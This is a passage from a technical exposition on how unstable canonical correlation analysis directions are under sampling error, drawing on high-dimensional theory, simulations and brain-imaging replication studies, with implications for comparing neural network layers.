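| $\rho_j$ | $\rho_k$ | Multiplier $m_{jk}$ | Inputs for a typical leak of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 160 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.7 | 1,100 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 49 | 20,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 3.0 | 1,200 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 2,800 | 1.1 million |

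The two-neuron example from the first section meets the condition on dimensions, so the formula applies if its data are normal. Its correlations are 0.9 and 0.5, and neuron $x_2$ has a true coefficient of 0 in the first direction and 1.67 in the second. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error of its coefficient in the first direction is $\sqrt{0.40\times1.67^2/1000}$, or about 0.03. If the second correlation rises to 0.88 and nothing else changes, the standard error becomes 0.37. The estimated coefficient of $x_2$ in the first direction would then routinely be 0.3 or 0.4, with either sign, even though its true value is 0. Restoring the original precision would take about 125,000 inputs.

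The weaker of two directions also moves more. The multiplier is 0.40 for the leak from the 0.5 direction into the 0.9 direction and 1.6 for the reverse. The two multipliers differ only in the factor $1-\rho_j^2$, which is 0.19 for the 0.9 direction and 0.75 for the 0.5 direction.

A leak between two directions leaves the plane they span unchanged. Suppose we add a third pair with a correlation of 0.5 to the pairs at 0.9 and 0.88. The first two directions may swap much of their content from sample to sample, but the third leaks into them with multipliers of only 0.40 and 0.52. A few hundred inputs therefore determine the plane well, although each direction within it needs tens of thousands, so a claim about the shared subspace can hold even when a claim about its second axis does not.

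### Why correlations near 1 are partly protected

The pairs 0.99 and 0.98, and 0.50 and 0.49, have the same gap, but their multipliers differ by a factor of almost a thousand. To see why, write $a=1-\rho_j^2$ and $b=1-\rho_k^2$ for the shares of variance that the two pairs leave unexplained. The multiplier becomes

$$m_{jk}=\frac{a\,(a+b-2ab)}{(b-a)^2}.$$

When both correlations are near 1, the product $2ab$ is negligible, and what remains depends only on the ratio of $b$ to $a$. For 0.99 and 0.98, the unexplained share roughly doubles from 0.020 to 0.040, which gives a multiplier of about 3. For 0.999 and 0.998, the share also roughly doubles, so the multiplier is again about 3, although the gap between the correlations is ten times smaller.

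Accidental correlations come from the part of each variate that the other does not explain, and this part is very small when the pair's correlation is near 1. When $\rho_j=1$, the two variates agree on every input and therefore in every sample. With enough inputs, CCA then recovers the direction without error, provided that no other pair also has a correlation of 1.

A high correlation gives only partial protection, because correlations near 1 can also be close to each other. For 0.99 and 0.9899, the multiplier is about 20,000. Two similar layers may well have dozens of correlations between 0.95 and 1, so judging a direction's stability requires checking the neighbouring correlations as well as its own.

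### Layers of unequal size

Network layers often differ in width, which violates the condition $p=q$, and Kessler and Levina found that intervals based on the formula fail without it. Tran and Li (2026), in *Inference for Directions in Canonical Correlation Analysis with Partially Paired Data*, remove the condition for testing whether a given coefficient of the leading direction is zero, as one would to check whether a neuron contributes at all. Their variance has the same multipliers as Anderson's, but the sum covers all $p-1$ other directions on that side. If one layer has more neurons than the other, its extra directions have no counterpart and count as having a correlation of zero. Each adds a multiplier of $(1-\rho_1^2)/\rho_1^2$, which is 0.23 when $\rho_1=0.9$.

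Tran and Li's proof assumes normal data, a non-shrinking gap between the squares of the two largest correlations, and a total number of variables that grows more slowly than the sample size. The normality assumption may matter less than the others. In simulations with 21 variables on one side, 4 on the other and 3,056 observations, Tran and Li drew data from five distributions, including a skewed exponential and a heavy-tailed $t$. A test at the 5 percent level rejected a true zero in 3.8 to 6.8 percent of runs. But all five datasets were linear mixtures of independent variables, a milder departure from normality than activations may show.

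### A steady variate with unsteady coefficients

The size of a leak describes how much the variate changes, but the coefficients can change far more when neurons are strongly correlated. For example, two neurons $x_1$ and $x_2$ might have unit variance and a correlation of 0.99, and the true first variate might be $x_1$, with coefficients $(1,0)$. The other direction on that side is then the part of $x_2$ that $x_1$ does not explain, rescaled to unit variance. Because that part is small, rescaling makes its coefficients large, about $(-7.0,\,7.1)$.

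A leak of 0.1, which is typical with 5,000 inputs when the correlations are 0.9 and 0.88, changes the first direction from $(1,0)$ to about $(0.30,\,0.71)$. The new variate still correlates at 0.995 with the old one, so the change hardly matters to anyone who uses only the variate. But the second neuron now has the larger coefficient, so it replaces the first as the most important neuron. Of the three readings in the previous section, the one based on coefficients is therefore the most sensitive to sampling error.

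### Too few inputs per neuron

A large gap is not enough when there are many neurons. Suppose that only one true correlation differs from zero. Each of the other $p-1$ directions then leaks only a little into the first, but the leaks add up. With Tran and Li's multipliers, the expected sum of the squared leaks is

$$\frac{p-1}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2}.$$

For a layer of 512 neurons and a squared correlation of 0.5, this is 0.05 with 10,000 inputs, which tilts the direction by about 13 degrees. With 2,000 inputs it is 0.26, a tilt of about 27 degrees. The estimate for 2,000 inputs is much too low, because the approximation omits terms that become large when $p$ is a sizeable fraction of $N$.

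Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2026), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, give a theory for this situation in which $p$, $q$ and $N$ grow in fixed proportion, with $N$ larger than $p+q$. In the basic version, one pair of variates, which they call the signal, has a true correlation $\rho$, and the rest is noise that is uncorrelated between the two sides. Their theorem, stated in terms of $t_x=N/p-1$ and $t_y=N/q-1$, has three parts.

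**Detection.** The signal stands out from the noise only if

$$\rho^2>\frac{1}{\sqrt{t_x\,t_y}}.$$

Wachter showed in 1980 that noise alone produces a range of sample correlations. Below the threshold, the largest sample correlation converges to the upper edge of that range, so it is no larger than it would be for two unrelated datasets.

**Inflation.** Above the threshold, the largest squared correlation in the sample approaches

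$$z=\frac{(t_x\rho^2+1)(t_y\rho^2+1)}{\rho^2(t_x+1)(t_y+1)},$$

which always exceeds the true $\rho^2$. (Bao and colleagues had already proved the results on detection and inflation in 2019.)

**Angle.** The angle $\theta_x$ between the estimated variate and the true one, computed on the same inputs, approaches a value given by

$$\sin^2\theta_x=\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,t_x}{t_xt_y\rho^2-1}\cdot\frac{t_y\rho^2+1}{t_x\rho^2+1}.$$

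Swapping $x$ and $y$ gives the angle on the other side. Neither angle is ever zero.

For two layers of fixed width, the angle shrinks as $N$ grows, because more inputs raise the sample-to-dimension ratio. The theorem shows that the angle does not vanish when the layers grow along with $N$, so a large $N$ is not sufficient by itself. For example, ten thousand inputs are plenty for 50 neurons but too few for 5,000.

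### Worked angles

Bykhovskaya and Gorin's main example has 1,000 variables on one side, 1,500 on the other, 8,000 samples and a squared correlation of 0.49. This is well above the detection threshold of 0.18. The formulas give angles of 25.2 degrees on the smaller side and 28.4 degrees on the larger one. The largest squared correlation in the sample should be about 0.66, so a true correlation of 0.70 appears as 0.81. At these sizes, noise alone would produce correlations of up to 0.72, slightly more than the signal's true correlation.

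When the two layers have equal width, the angle simplifies to $\sin^2\theta=(1-\rho^2)\,t/(t^2\rho^2-1)$, and the threshold condition becomes $\rho^2>1/t$. The table applies this formula to two layers of 512 neurons that share one signal with a squared correlation of 0.5.

| Inputs | Inputs per neuron | Detection threshold for $\rho^2$ | Largest squared correlation from noise alone | Largest squared correlation with the signal | Angle |
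|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.9 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.90 | near 90° |
| 2,000 | 3.9 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 42.2° |
| 5,000 | 9.8 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 20.0° |
| 10,000 | 19.5 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 13.5° |
| 50,000 | 97.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 5.8° |

With 1,500 inputs, the signal is below the threshold and CCA cannot find it, even though there are almost three times as many inputs as neurons on each side. With 2,000, the signal is barely above what noise produces, and the variate is 42 degrees off. Once the ratio of inputs to neurons is large, halving the angle takes about four times as many inputs. Helmer and colleagues had found a similar dependence on this ratio by simulation.

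The sample correlation is also misleading, because it is highest in the rows where the direction is least accurate. A direction with a sample correlation of 0.95 (the square root of 0.90) may be pure noise.

### From one sample to another

Bykhovskaya and Gorin measure the angle between variates on the inputs used for fitting. Pu, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory for Sample Canonical Direction Alignment in High-Dimensional Spiked CCA*, study the direction itself, in whitened coordinates. For normal data with a single signal, or several distinct ones, the squared cosine between the estimated and true direction approaches

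$$\frac{1}{1+d},\qquad d=\frac{c_1(1-\rho^2)\big((1-c_2)\rho^2+c_2\big)}{(1-c_1)(1-c_2)\rho^4-c_1c_2},$$

where $c_1=p/N$ and $c_2=q/N$. They also prove that it falls to zero below the detection threshold, which Bykhovskaya and Gorin expected for their angles but did not prove. For small $c_1$ and $c_2$, $d$ reduces to the sum of squared leaks above, so the classical theory is the limit of this one with many inputs per neuron.

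For the two 512-neuron layers, the formula gives an angle between the estimated and true directions of 46 degrees with 2,000 inputs and 14 degrees with 10,000. These angles are a little larger than those in the table because they describe new inputs. In whitened coordinates, the cosine of the angle between two directions equals the correlation between their variates on unlimited new data. With 2,000 inputs, the estimated variate would therefore have a correlation of only 0.69 with the true one on new inputs.

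Two estimates from separate samples agree with each other even less than each agrees with the true direction. The angle between an estimate and the true direction hardly varies between samples, but the direction of the error is random. With hundreds of dimensions, the errors of two independent estimates are almost perpendicular, so the cosine between the estimates is about the square of the cosine between each estimate and the true direction. The cosine between the estimates is then 0.48 (about 62 degrees) with 2,000 inputs and 0.94 (about 19 degrees) with 10,000. Two research groups could therefore run the same two networks on separate sets of 2,000 images, find nearly the same inflated correlation, and report quite different directions.

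### Estimating the angle from data

In practice the true correlation is unknown, but one can estimate it from the sample. Squared sample correlations clearly above the range expected from noise are treated as signals, and inverting the formula for $z$ gives an estimate of $\rho^2$ for each. The formula for the angle then gives the likely accuracy of each variate.

Bykhovskaya and Gorin, and Pu and colleagues, apply this to a small dataset from a Welsh limestone grassland, with 8 plant species and 6 soil variables measured at 45 sites. The largest squared correlation is 0.83, above the noise edge of 0.524. Working backwards from 0.83 gives an estimated true squared correlation of 0.75. The estimated angles between the true and sample variates are 14 degrees for soil and 16 for species. Pu and colleagues' formula gives 17 degrees for the species direction. The second squared correlation, 0.520,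 is just below the edge, but the edge is approximate with only 45 sites, so this doesn't settle whether a second signal exists.

Pu and colleagues treat the high alignment as a measure of how reliably one can interpret the printed coefficients. This seems too generous, because their model assumes whitened coordinates, as they acknowledge, while the printed coefficients refer to the original variables. Three of the six soil variables are products of the other three, so the two sets may be strongly correlated. An accurate variate can then have very inaccurate coefficients, as in the example with near-duplicate neurons.

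A second application shows both causes of instability at once. Bykhovskaya and Gorin compare 80 cyclical and 80 non-cyclical stocks over 521 weeks and find three signals.

| Signal | Squared correlation in sample | Estimated true value | Estimated angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 10.8° |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 31.0° |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 38.2° |

These angles account for the small number of weeks per stock, but the formula for them assumes well-separated signals. According to Bykhovskaya and Gorin, close signals add an error of order $1/(N\delta^2)$, where $\delta$ is the smallest spacing between the true squared correlations. Here $\delta$ is about 0.09, which makes that term roughly 0.24, up to an unknown constant. The squared sines for the second and third signals are 0.27 and 0.38, so the extra error could be nearly as large as these values. It should be much smaller for the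 first signal, which is far from the others.

### Forced perfect correlations

The theorem requires $N>p+q$ because CCA breaks down for geometric reasons when $p+q$ exceeds $N$. Two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always share at least a line. Similarly, when $p+q>N$, subspaces of dimensions $p$ and $q$ in an $N$-dimensional space must share at least $p+q-N$ dimensions. Each shared dimension produces a canonical correlation of 1, so at least $p+q-N$ of the correlations equal 1, as Bykhovskaya and Gorin point out.

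For two 512-neuron layers and 1,000 inputs, at least 24 correlations must equal 1, or 25 if the columns are centred, because centring removes one dimension from the space. This would happen even if one network processed photographs and the other processed unrelated sentences. The corresponding directions are arbitrary, both because the shared subspace depends on the sample and because the tie at 1 allows any rotation within it. The remaining correlations stay below 1 and might still contain information about the true ones, but Bykhovskaya and Gorin say that how to extract it is an open question.

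In the 512-neuron table, the largest squared correlation from noise alone rises gradually as the number of inputs falls, from 0.19 with 10,000 inputs to 0.90 with 1,500 and 1 with 1,024. A series of correlations just below 1 can therefore be nearly as uninformative as a series of correlations of exactly 1.

If either layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, its activations generally span the whole space, and every correlation is 1. Lee (2016), in *High-Dimension, Low Sample Size Asymptotics of Canonical Correlation Analysis*, notes that infinitely many pairs of directions then correlate perfectly. A pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that ignores directions in which the sample has no variance, still gives a single answer. Lee analysed this estimate for a fixed sample size and a growing number of variables, with one truly correlated pair. If the variance of one principal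 component grows faster than the number of variables, the estimated direction converges to that component, whether or not it is the true canonical direction. If no component dominates in this way, the estimate becomes perpendicular to the true direction. The pseudoinverse's answer therefore reflects variance within one dataset more than agreement between the two.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves a related result that applies to more than CCA. Consider any similarity score that does not change under invertible linear maps of a layer's neurons. If two layers have the same width, and their activation matrices both have rank $N$, the score cannot tell them apart. The proof is short. The rows of each matrix are linearly independent, so some invertible matrix $A$ turns the first into the second, $X'=XA$. Since the score ignores $A$, it must give $X$ and $X'$ the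 same similarity to any third representation $Z$:

$$s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(X',Z).$$

A trained layer and a random one would get the same score. According to the paper, some convolutional layers have more neurons than their training set has examples, so even the entire training set would be too small for a meaningful comparison. The theorem covers every score with the same invariance, so switching to another of them would not help.

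SVCCA can avoid this problem because it lacks CCA's full invariance. After truncation, $p$ and $q$ count the retained singular vectors instead of the neurons, so keeping fewer of them also raises the sample-to-dimension ratio. But the theory above applies to variables fixed in advance, and SVCCA selects them from the same data.

### Assumptions that activations may break

The high-dimensional theory allows several signals, as long as their correlations are distinct and their number stays fixed as the dimensions grow. In a simulation with true correlations of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.70, Bykhovskaya and Gorin's predictions were all within 0.7 degrees of the observed angles. However, two networks trained on the same task may share hundreds of signals, with correlations that decline smoothly. The formulas treat all the remaining directions as having zero correlation, so they probably underestimate the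 tilt. For a direction with $\rho^2=0.5$, another direction with a squared correlation of 0.3 adds 6.25 times as much to the predicted squared tilt as one with a squared correlation of 0. If 100 of the other 511 directions were at about 0.3 and the rest at 0, the classical formula would predict a tilt of 18 degrees with 10,000 inputs, compared with 13 if all 511 were at 0.

**Independent inputs.** Both theories assume that the rows of the activation matrix are independent draws, but words from one document, frames from one video and positions within one image are not independent. A matrix with 40,000 rows from 2,000 sentences may contain far less information than one with rows from 40,000 separate sentences. Bykhovskaya and Gorin can relax the assumption for the signal or the noise, but not both, and in activations both probably depend on the document or image. The duplicated rows in bootstrap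 samples are a further complication.

**Near-normal moments.** Bykhovskaya and Gorin's extension of their theorem beyond normal data still requires the signal's fourth moments to match those of a normal distribution. For a single variable, this means that its kurtosis, the average fourth power of its deviation from the mean divided by the square of the variance, is 3. The kurtosis of a single neuron can be far from 3. A normal variable passed through a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero, has a kurtosis of 5.4. A neuron that is either off or fully on, and on for 1 percent of inputs, has a kurtosis of 98. Variates add up many neurons, which tends to bring them closer to normal, but a variate that depends on a few rarely active neurons would not get much closer.

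The angles seem fairly robust to departures from normality. Bykhovskaya and Gorin repeated their main example with uniform noise and with very heavy-tailed noise, a $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom. The angles were 25.4 and 29.6 degrees with uniform noise and 25.9 and 29.8 degrees with $t$ noise, against predictions of 25.2 and 28.4. Each figure comes from a single simulation, and only the noise was non-normal.

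Muirhead and Waternaux (1980), in *Asymptotic Distributions in Canonical Correlation-Analysis and Other Multivariate Procedures for Non-Normal Populations*, showed that the large-sample distribution of the canonical correlations depends on fourth-order moments and is sensitive to departures from normality. Bykhovskaya and Gorin likewise expect non-normal data to affect the size of the fluctuations around the limits more than the limits themselves. Standard errors from a normal-theory formula are therefore riskier than predictions of a typical angle, which is one reason to estimate the spread by resampling.

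Bykhovskaya and Gorin also suggest a way to check whether their model suits a dataset. Apart from the values produced by signals, a histogram of the squared sample correlations should follow the curve that Wachter derived for pure noise, as it roughly does for the stocks. For two layers with hundreds of shared signals, the histogram probably would not follow that curve, and the predicted angles would then be unreliable.

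## Simulations and brain-imaging studies: how unstable the directions are in practice

Theory predicts how far a canonical direction moves between samples when the data meet the theory's assumptions. Brain-imaging researchers have measured this movement directly because they often publish CCA coefficients as findings. In a typical study, each row is a person, one dataset holds brain measurements, and the other holds questionnaire answers and test scores. The researchers interpret the first canonical pair as a pattern linking brain and behaviour. That interpretation fails if a second group of people would give a different pattern.

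### Simulations with a known direction

Helmer and colleagues generated synthetic datasets in which they knew the true first pair of canonical directions. Within each side, the variances of the principal components fall off as a power law, as they do in several real datasets. The simulation draws a random direction on each side and keeps it only if it carries more than half the variance of an average principal component. It then sets the correlation between the two variates to a chosen value, sets all other correlations between the sides to zero, and samples from a normal distribution with the resulting covariance.

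In the main runs, they set the true correlation to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, used between 2 and 64 variables on each side, and varied the sample size. For most settings, they drew 100 datasets from each of 25 covariance matrices. They defined the error in a direction as one minus the absolute cosine between the true and estimated coefficient vectors, and used the larger of the two sides' errors. They aimed for an error of at most 10 percent, which still allows an angle of up to 26 degrees between the two vectors.

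At a true correlation of 0.3, CCA needed about 50 people per variable to meet this target on every measure. Helmer and colleagues count the variables on both sides together, so if the two sides have equal numbers of variables, this means about 100 people for each variable on one side. A typical study of brain and behaviour has about five people per variable by the same count.

They also released the simulator as a software package, gemmr. For 5 variables on one side and 10 on the other, gemmr's *Sample size calculation* gives the sample sizes below, in number of people. The first results column shows the sample size needed to detect the correlation 90 percent of the time, and the other columns show the sizes needed to keep each error within 10 percent.

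| True correlation | Detection | Correlation | Variates | Loadings | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,971 | 7,334 | 4,695 | 4,715 | 11,599 |
| 0.3 | 322 | 575 | 432 | 514 | 1,063 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 176 | 142 | 183 | 350 |

Estimating the coefficients reliably takes three to four times as many people as detecting a correlation. A study can therefore be large enough to detect a correlation but much too small for its coefficients to be interpretable.

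Estimating the coefficients also takes about 2.5 times as many people as estimating the variates, because coefficients on low-variance components can change a lot without affecting the variate, as with the two nearly identical neurons earlier. The factor of 2.5 is specific to these simulated variances and would probably be larger for a layer whose variances fall off more steeply. For the variate, the classical formula for the sum of squared leaks predicts that about 390 people would keep the error within 10 percent at a true correlation of 0.3, close to the 432 in the table.

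### What published correlations reflect

Helmer and colleagues also collected 100 CCAs from 31 publications on brain and behaviour. Most had fewer than 10 people per variable. The number of people per variable alone accounted for 83 percent of the variation in the reported correlations (on a logarithmic scale), even though the studies covered different brain measures, behaviours and populations.

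Sampling noise would produce this regularity. gemmr's *Analysis of prior literature* fits a line to simulated data whose rows were shuffled to remove any true association. The line gives a first correlation of about 0.53 at five people per variable, and 0.80 for 441 people with 100 variables on each side. Several published analyses of that second size reported correlations between 0.84 and 0.88. Most of the published results were compatible with true correlations anywhere from 0 to about 0.5. The reported values may also be somewhat too high because researchers can try several analyses and report the best one.

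An extreme case comes from research on depression. In 2017, Drysdale and colleagues used CCA to relate brain connectivity to symptoms and reported four subtypes of the illness. Dinga and colleagues (2019) applied the same procedure to their own data in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.98, but neither was significant in a permutation test, and both fell to about zero in cross-validation.

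The procedure used only about 1.3 people per variable. It also began by selecting, from roughly 30,000 connectivity measures, the 150 that correlated most with the symptoms in the same data. According to Dinga and colleagues, the original study's significance calculations did not account for this selection, so its evidence was probably weaker than it appeared.

A correlation of 0.99 would not be surprising even without the selection step. An entry in gemmr's list that appears to be this analysis has 187 people, 150 brain variables and 17 symptom variables. For two unrelated datasets of that size, Wachter's formula gives a largest sample correlation of about 0.99. By the detection threshold in the previous section, CCA could have detected a true correlation only if it was above about 0.8. The failed replication therefore removes the evidence for this particular link between connectivity and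 symptoms, but does not rule out a weaker one.

### Comparing separate groups of people

In real data nobody knows the true direction, but researchers can compare the directions estimated from two non-overlapping groups of people. Helmer and colleagues did this with brain scans and behavioural measures from 948 people in the Human Connectome Project and 20,000 in the UK Biobank. They reduced the brain and behavioural data to 100 principal components each, then repeatedly drew pairs of non-overlapping groups, each containing up to half of the people.

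In the Human Connectome Project, the coefficients from the two groups had little in common at any sample size. The largest groups had 474 people each, or 2.4 per variable. In the UK Biobank, the similarity between the two groups' coefficients approached 1 for the largest groups, which had 10,000 people each, or 50 per variable. The UK Biobank correlation settled at about 0.5. If the true correlation in the Human Connectome Project is also 0.5, its square is 0.25, just below the detection threshold of 0.27 for 474 people and 100 variables on each side. The theory would then predict that the two groups give unrelated directions.

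Permutation tests on both full datasets gave *p*-values of 0.003 or less, so a correlation can be highly significant even when its coefficients do not replicate. When Helmer and colleagues kept fewer components for the Human Connectome Project (68 brain and 32 behavioural, as one selection method suggested), the coefficients became more stable and the cross-validated correlation rose.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability test of canonical correlation analysis for studying brain‐behavior relationships*, varied the strength of the correlation within one dataset. For each setting, they split 936 healthy young adults from Tianjin into halves of 468 a thousand times. They kept 50 components of the behavioural and demographic data, and between 50 and 450 components of the brain data. Gender, height and weight dominated the first canonical pair, so they repeated the whole analysis without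 those three variables. The table gives the results for grey matter volume with 50 components on each side and no overlap between the halves. Similarity is the absolute correlation between the loadings from the two halves.

| | All variables | Without gender, height and weight |
|---|---|---|
| First canonical correlation | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Average difference in that correlation between halves | 0.008 | 0.02 |
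| Average similarity of brain loadings | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Range of that similarity | 0.79 to 0.86 | 0 to 0.62 |

In both cases, the correlation was almost the same in the two halves, so a stable correlation is little evidence that the directions are stable. (The paper describes the second difference as 25 times the first, but by its own figures the ratio is 2.5.) A test on 700 people from the Human Connectome Project showed the same pattern.

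Yang and colleagues call the correlation in the second case moderate, which seems to overstate it. With 468 people and 50 variables on each side, noise alone produces a largest correlation of about 0.62, close to the observed 0.65. Correcting for inflation gives a true correlation of roughly 0.48, compared with 0.86 in the first case. This weaker correlation also explains why statistical significance in the second case often differed between the halves.

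They also conclude that results with such a correlation stay unstable at ratios as high as 46.8 people per variable. But they reached these ratios by keeping as few as 10 brain components, while the other side still had 50. The ratio on that side never rose above 9.4, so the experiment does not show what happens with many people per variable on both sides.

One of their checks is directly relevant to SVCCA. They had run principal component analysis separately in each half, so the components could differ between halves. Fixing the components in advance on all 936 people hardly changed the similarity of the loadings when the correlation was strong. It made a much bigger difference when they applied the coefficients from one half to the other. With separately computed components, the resulting correlations and their significance were highly inconsistent even when the original correlation was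 strong. A coefficient for component 7 can't be meaningfully applied to the other half if component 7 is a different combination of variables there.

### Nine thousand children

Even with a large sample, a direction can be unstable if the true correlation is low. Nakua and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships*, used data from more than 9,000 children aged 9 to 11 in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study. They related the thickness of the cortex in each region of a standard brain atlas to scores from either a checklist of behavioural problems or a set of cognitive tests.

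They compared CCA with partial least squares (PLS), which finds the pair of weighted sums with the highest covariance instead of the highest correlation. Unlike CCA, PLS therefore favours combinations with high variance. The strengths in the table are singular values, which for CCA are canonical correlations. The PLS values are on a different scale, so the strengths can be compared only within a column.

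| Behavioural data | CCA | PLS | Significance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem checklist | 0.13 | 0.39 | *p* < 0.001 | Not consistently stable or reproducible |
| Cognitive tests | 0.21 | 0.43 | *p* < 0.001 | Stable and reproducible |

Nakua and colleagues attribute the contrast to the statistical characteristics of the behavioural measures. For CCA, the strength of the correlation may be enough to explain the contrast. The atlas has 68 regions, and if each set of behavioural data had about ten scores, noise alone would give a correlation of about 0.12. The checklist result is barely above that. Under the high-dimensional theory, the brain variate would then be roughly 50 degrees from the true one for the checklist and roughly 25 degrees for the cognitive tests. These figures are rough because they assume independent children and a single true correlation.

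This study had 78 variables in total and over 100 children per variable, more than twice the 50 samples per variable that Helmer and colleagues give for a correlation of 0.3. In their simulations, a true correlation of 0.1 requires far more samples per variable.

### Stable directions that are wrong

PLS directions can also be stable without being accurate. In Helmer and colleagues' simulations with few samples, PLS coefficients from separate datasets were often similar to each other but far from the truth. They had shifted towards the first principal component of their own set of variables. That component is comparatively easy to estimate, so it is similar across samples whether or not it is related to the other set of variables.

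CCA loadings drifted in this way in both the simulations and the brain data, but CCA coefficients did not. For standardised variables, multiplying a direction by $\Sigma_x$ gives its loadings and amplifies the part of the direction that lies along high-variance components. Even a random direction can therefore have loadings that resemble the first component.

*Static and dynamic fMRI-derived functional connectomes represent largely similar information*, which compares ways to measure brain connectivity, reports how strongly the behavioural side of each CCA and PLS solution correlated with the first behavioural component. For CCA, the correlations were 0.10 to 0.25 for coefficients and 0.60 to 0.75 for loadings. For PLS, they were about 0.80 for coefficients and about 1.00 for loadings.

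A bootstrap measures agreement between samples, so it would give narrow intervals even for loadings that mostly reflect the variances within one layer. One could check for this by shuffling the rows of one activation matrix, recomputing the loadings, and seeing whether they stay about the same.

### Does testing on new data solve the problem?

Researchers disagree about how much the inflation of sample correlations matters. Helmer and colleagues summarise a debate that followed a 2022 paper in which Marek and colleagues argued that finding reproducible links between brain and behaviour requires thousands of people. Some critics replied that researchers can expect larger effects in focused studies. Spisak and colleagues argued that cross-validation avoids the inflated correlations, so moderate samples can be enough.

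Cross-validation removes the inflation, but in the simulations, cross-validated correlations were too low by about as much as the in-sample ones were too high. *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* reports the same convergence in the UK Biobank. As samples grew, correlations fell in the training data and rose in the test data, where they reached 0.27 to 0.33, depending on the group of people. The test correlations exceeded those from shuffled data only in samples of at least 487 people.

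Test correlations are too low because the estimated directions are tilted. With a single true pair, the expected correlation on new data is

$$\rho\,\cos\theta_x\cos\theta_y,$$

where $\theta_x$ and $\theta_y$ are the angles between the estimated and true directions in whitened coordinates. For the two 512-neuron layers in the previous section, with 2,000 inputs and a true correlation of 0.71, the in-sample correlation would be 0.89 and the correlation on new inputs only 0.34. A large drop on new data is therefore a useful warning that the directions are inaccurate.

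A small drop is less informative. Suppose the first two true correlations are 0.90 and 0.88, and the estimated first pair is an equal mixture of the two true pairs. Each estimated direction is then 45 degrees from the true one, but the pair's correlation on new data is 0.89 instead of 0.90. The test correlation would also barely change if two nearly identical neurons exchanged their coefficients. Spisak and colleagues' reply is adequate for establishing whether a link exists or how well it predicts, but not for interpreting the coefficients.

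### When a few coefficients are reliable

The studies above mostly assess a direction as a whole, by a cosine or correlation across all its entries. A direction that fails such a test can still have a few coefficients that are reliably different from zero.

For example, suppose there are 101 uncorrelated variables of unit variance, one with a true coefficient of 0.8 and the other hundred with 0.06 each. With a typical sampling error of 0.07 per coefficient, the estimated direction is tilted about 35 degrees from the true one, and estimates from two separate samples have a cosine of only about 0.67. Unlike the small coefficients, the large one can clearly be distinguished from zero, but rescaling the noisy direction to unit variance shrinks its estimate to about 0.65. An interval for it could therefore correctly exclude zero but miss the true value.

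The Tianjin data showed a similar pattern. With all variables included, gender, height and weight had loadings above 0.75, while every other behavioural or demographic variable was below 0.2. Yang and colleagues also used a bootstrap to test the loading of each small volume of brain tissue. When they kept fewer than 150 brain components, some volumes had significant loadings in both halves, mainly in the thalamus, the caudate and the cerebellum. When they left out gender, height and weight, no volume had a significant loading in both halves. So a few entries can be trustworthy when the correlation is strong, but there may be none when it is weak.

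The two sides of a canonical pair can also differ in stability, which a single score for the pair would hide. In *Limited generalizability of multivariate brain-based dimensions of child psychiatric symptoms*, which also uses ABCD data, the loadings of the symptom scores were relatively stable across 1,000 bootstrap subsamples, while those of the brain components varied much more.

A single score for a direction doesn't show which of its coefficients are reliable, so each coefficient needs its own interval. Kessler and Levina used simulations to test how trustworthy these intervals are.

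### Rules of thumb

Published advice on sample size ranges from about 1.5 to 50 people per variable. The review *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* lists minimums of 10, 42 and 50, and notes that most of the studies it covers have fewer than 10 people per variable. The figure of 1.5 comes from Yang and colleagues, who found stable results at that ratio when the correlation was strong. They count only brain components as variables, and at ratios of this size they treated results as stable if the similarity of the loadings was above about 0.6.

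The guideline's first step is to reduce the data to about nine people per variable and check the correlation. If it is below 0.65, stability is not guaranteed. If it is above 0.8, one may keep up to half or two-thirds as many variables as people. The lower cut-off makes sense because, with nine people per variable in each set of variables, noise alone gives a correlation of about 0.63.

*Multivariate patterns among multimodal neuroimaging and clinical, cognitive, and daily functioning characteristics*, a study of bipolar disorder, cites the figure of 1.5 to justify its own ratio of just over 2 people per variable. A high correlation at such a ratio does not show that the true correlation is strong, because noise alone produces a correlation of about 0.87 when there are twice as many people as variables in total and each side has the same number of variables.

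The required ratio of people to variables depends on the true correlation. In the gemmr example with 15 variables, meeting all the targets takes about 840 people per variable at a true correlation of 0.1, 76 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.5. The ratio also rises with the number of variables. For 100 variables on one side and 50 on the other, gemmr's *Sample size calculator* gives 17,211 people at a correlation of 0.3, or 115 per variable. That is more than double the paper's 50 people per variable, although 150 variables is slightly beyond the range of the simulations behind the formula.

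### What carries over to neural networks

Sample size is a much smaller obstacle for networks than for brain-imaging studies. Extending gemmr's formula to two layers of 512 neurons gives a required sample of about 54,000 inputs at a true correlation of 0.5. This extrapolates far beyond the simulated range, so it indicates only the order of magnitude. Recruiting and scanning that many people would take years, but an image network can process that many images quickly. A network without random components also gives the same activations each time it receives the same input, whereas measurement error in scans and questionnaires lowers the correlations between them.

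Correlations between networks are often higher too, which brings the first pair closer to the stable case in the Tianjin data. Later pairs may not share this advantage. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of language models, the first correlation was 0.94 for the selected units' activations, but the mean was only 0.52. The tenth or twentieth pair may have a correlation similar to those in the UK Biobank.

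The brain studies provide little guidance on those later pairs. Helmer and colleagues simulated only one true correlation, and Yang and colleagues examined only the first pair. The simulations therefore have no second true correlation close to the first, and their sample sizes account for width and noise but not for a small spectral gap. Both groups expect later pairs to be less stable.

The required sample sizes also assume independent rows, so for networks they refer to separate images or documents, not to image patches or words.

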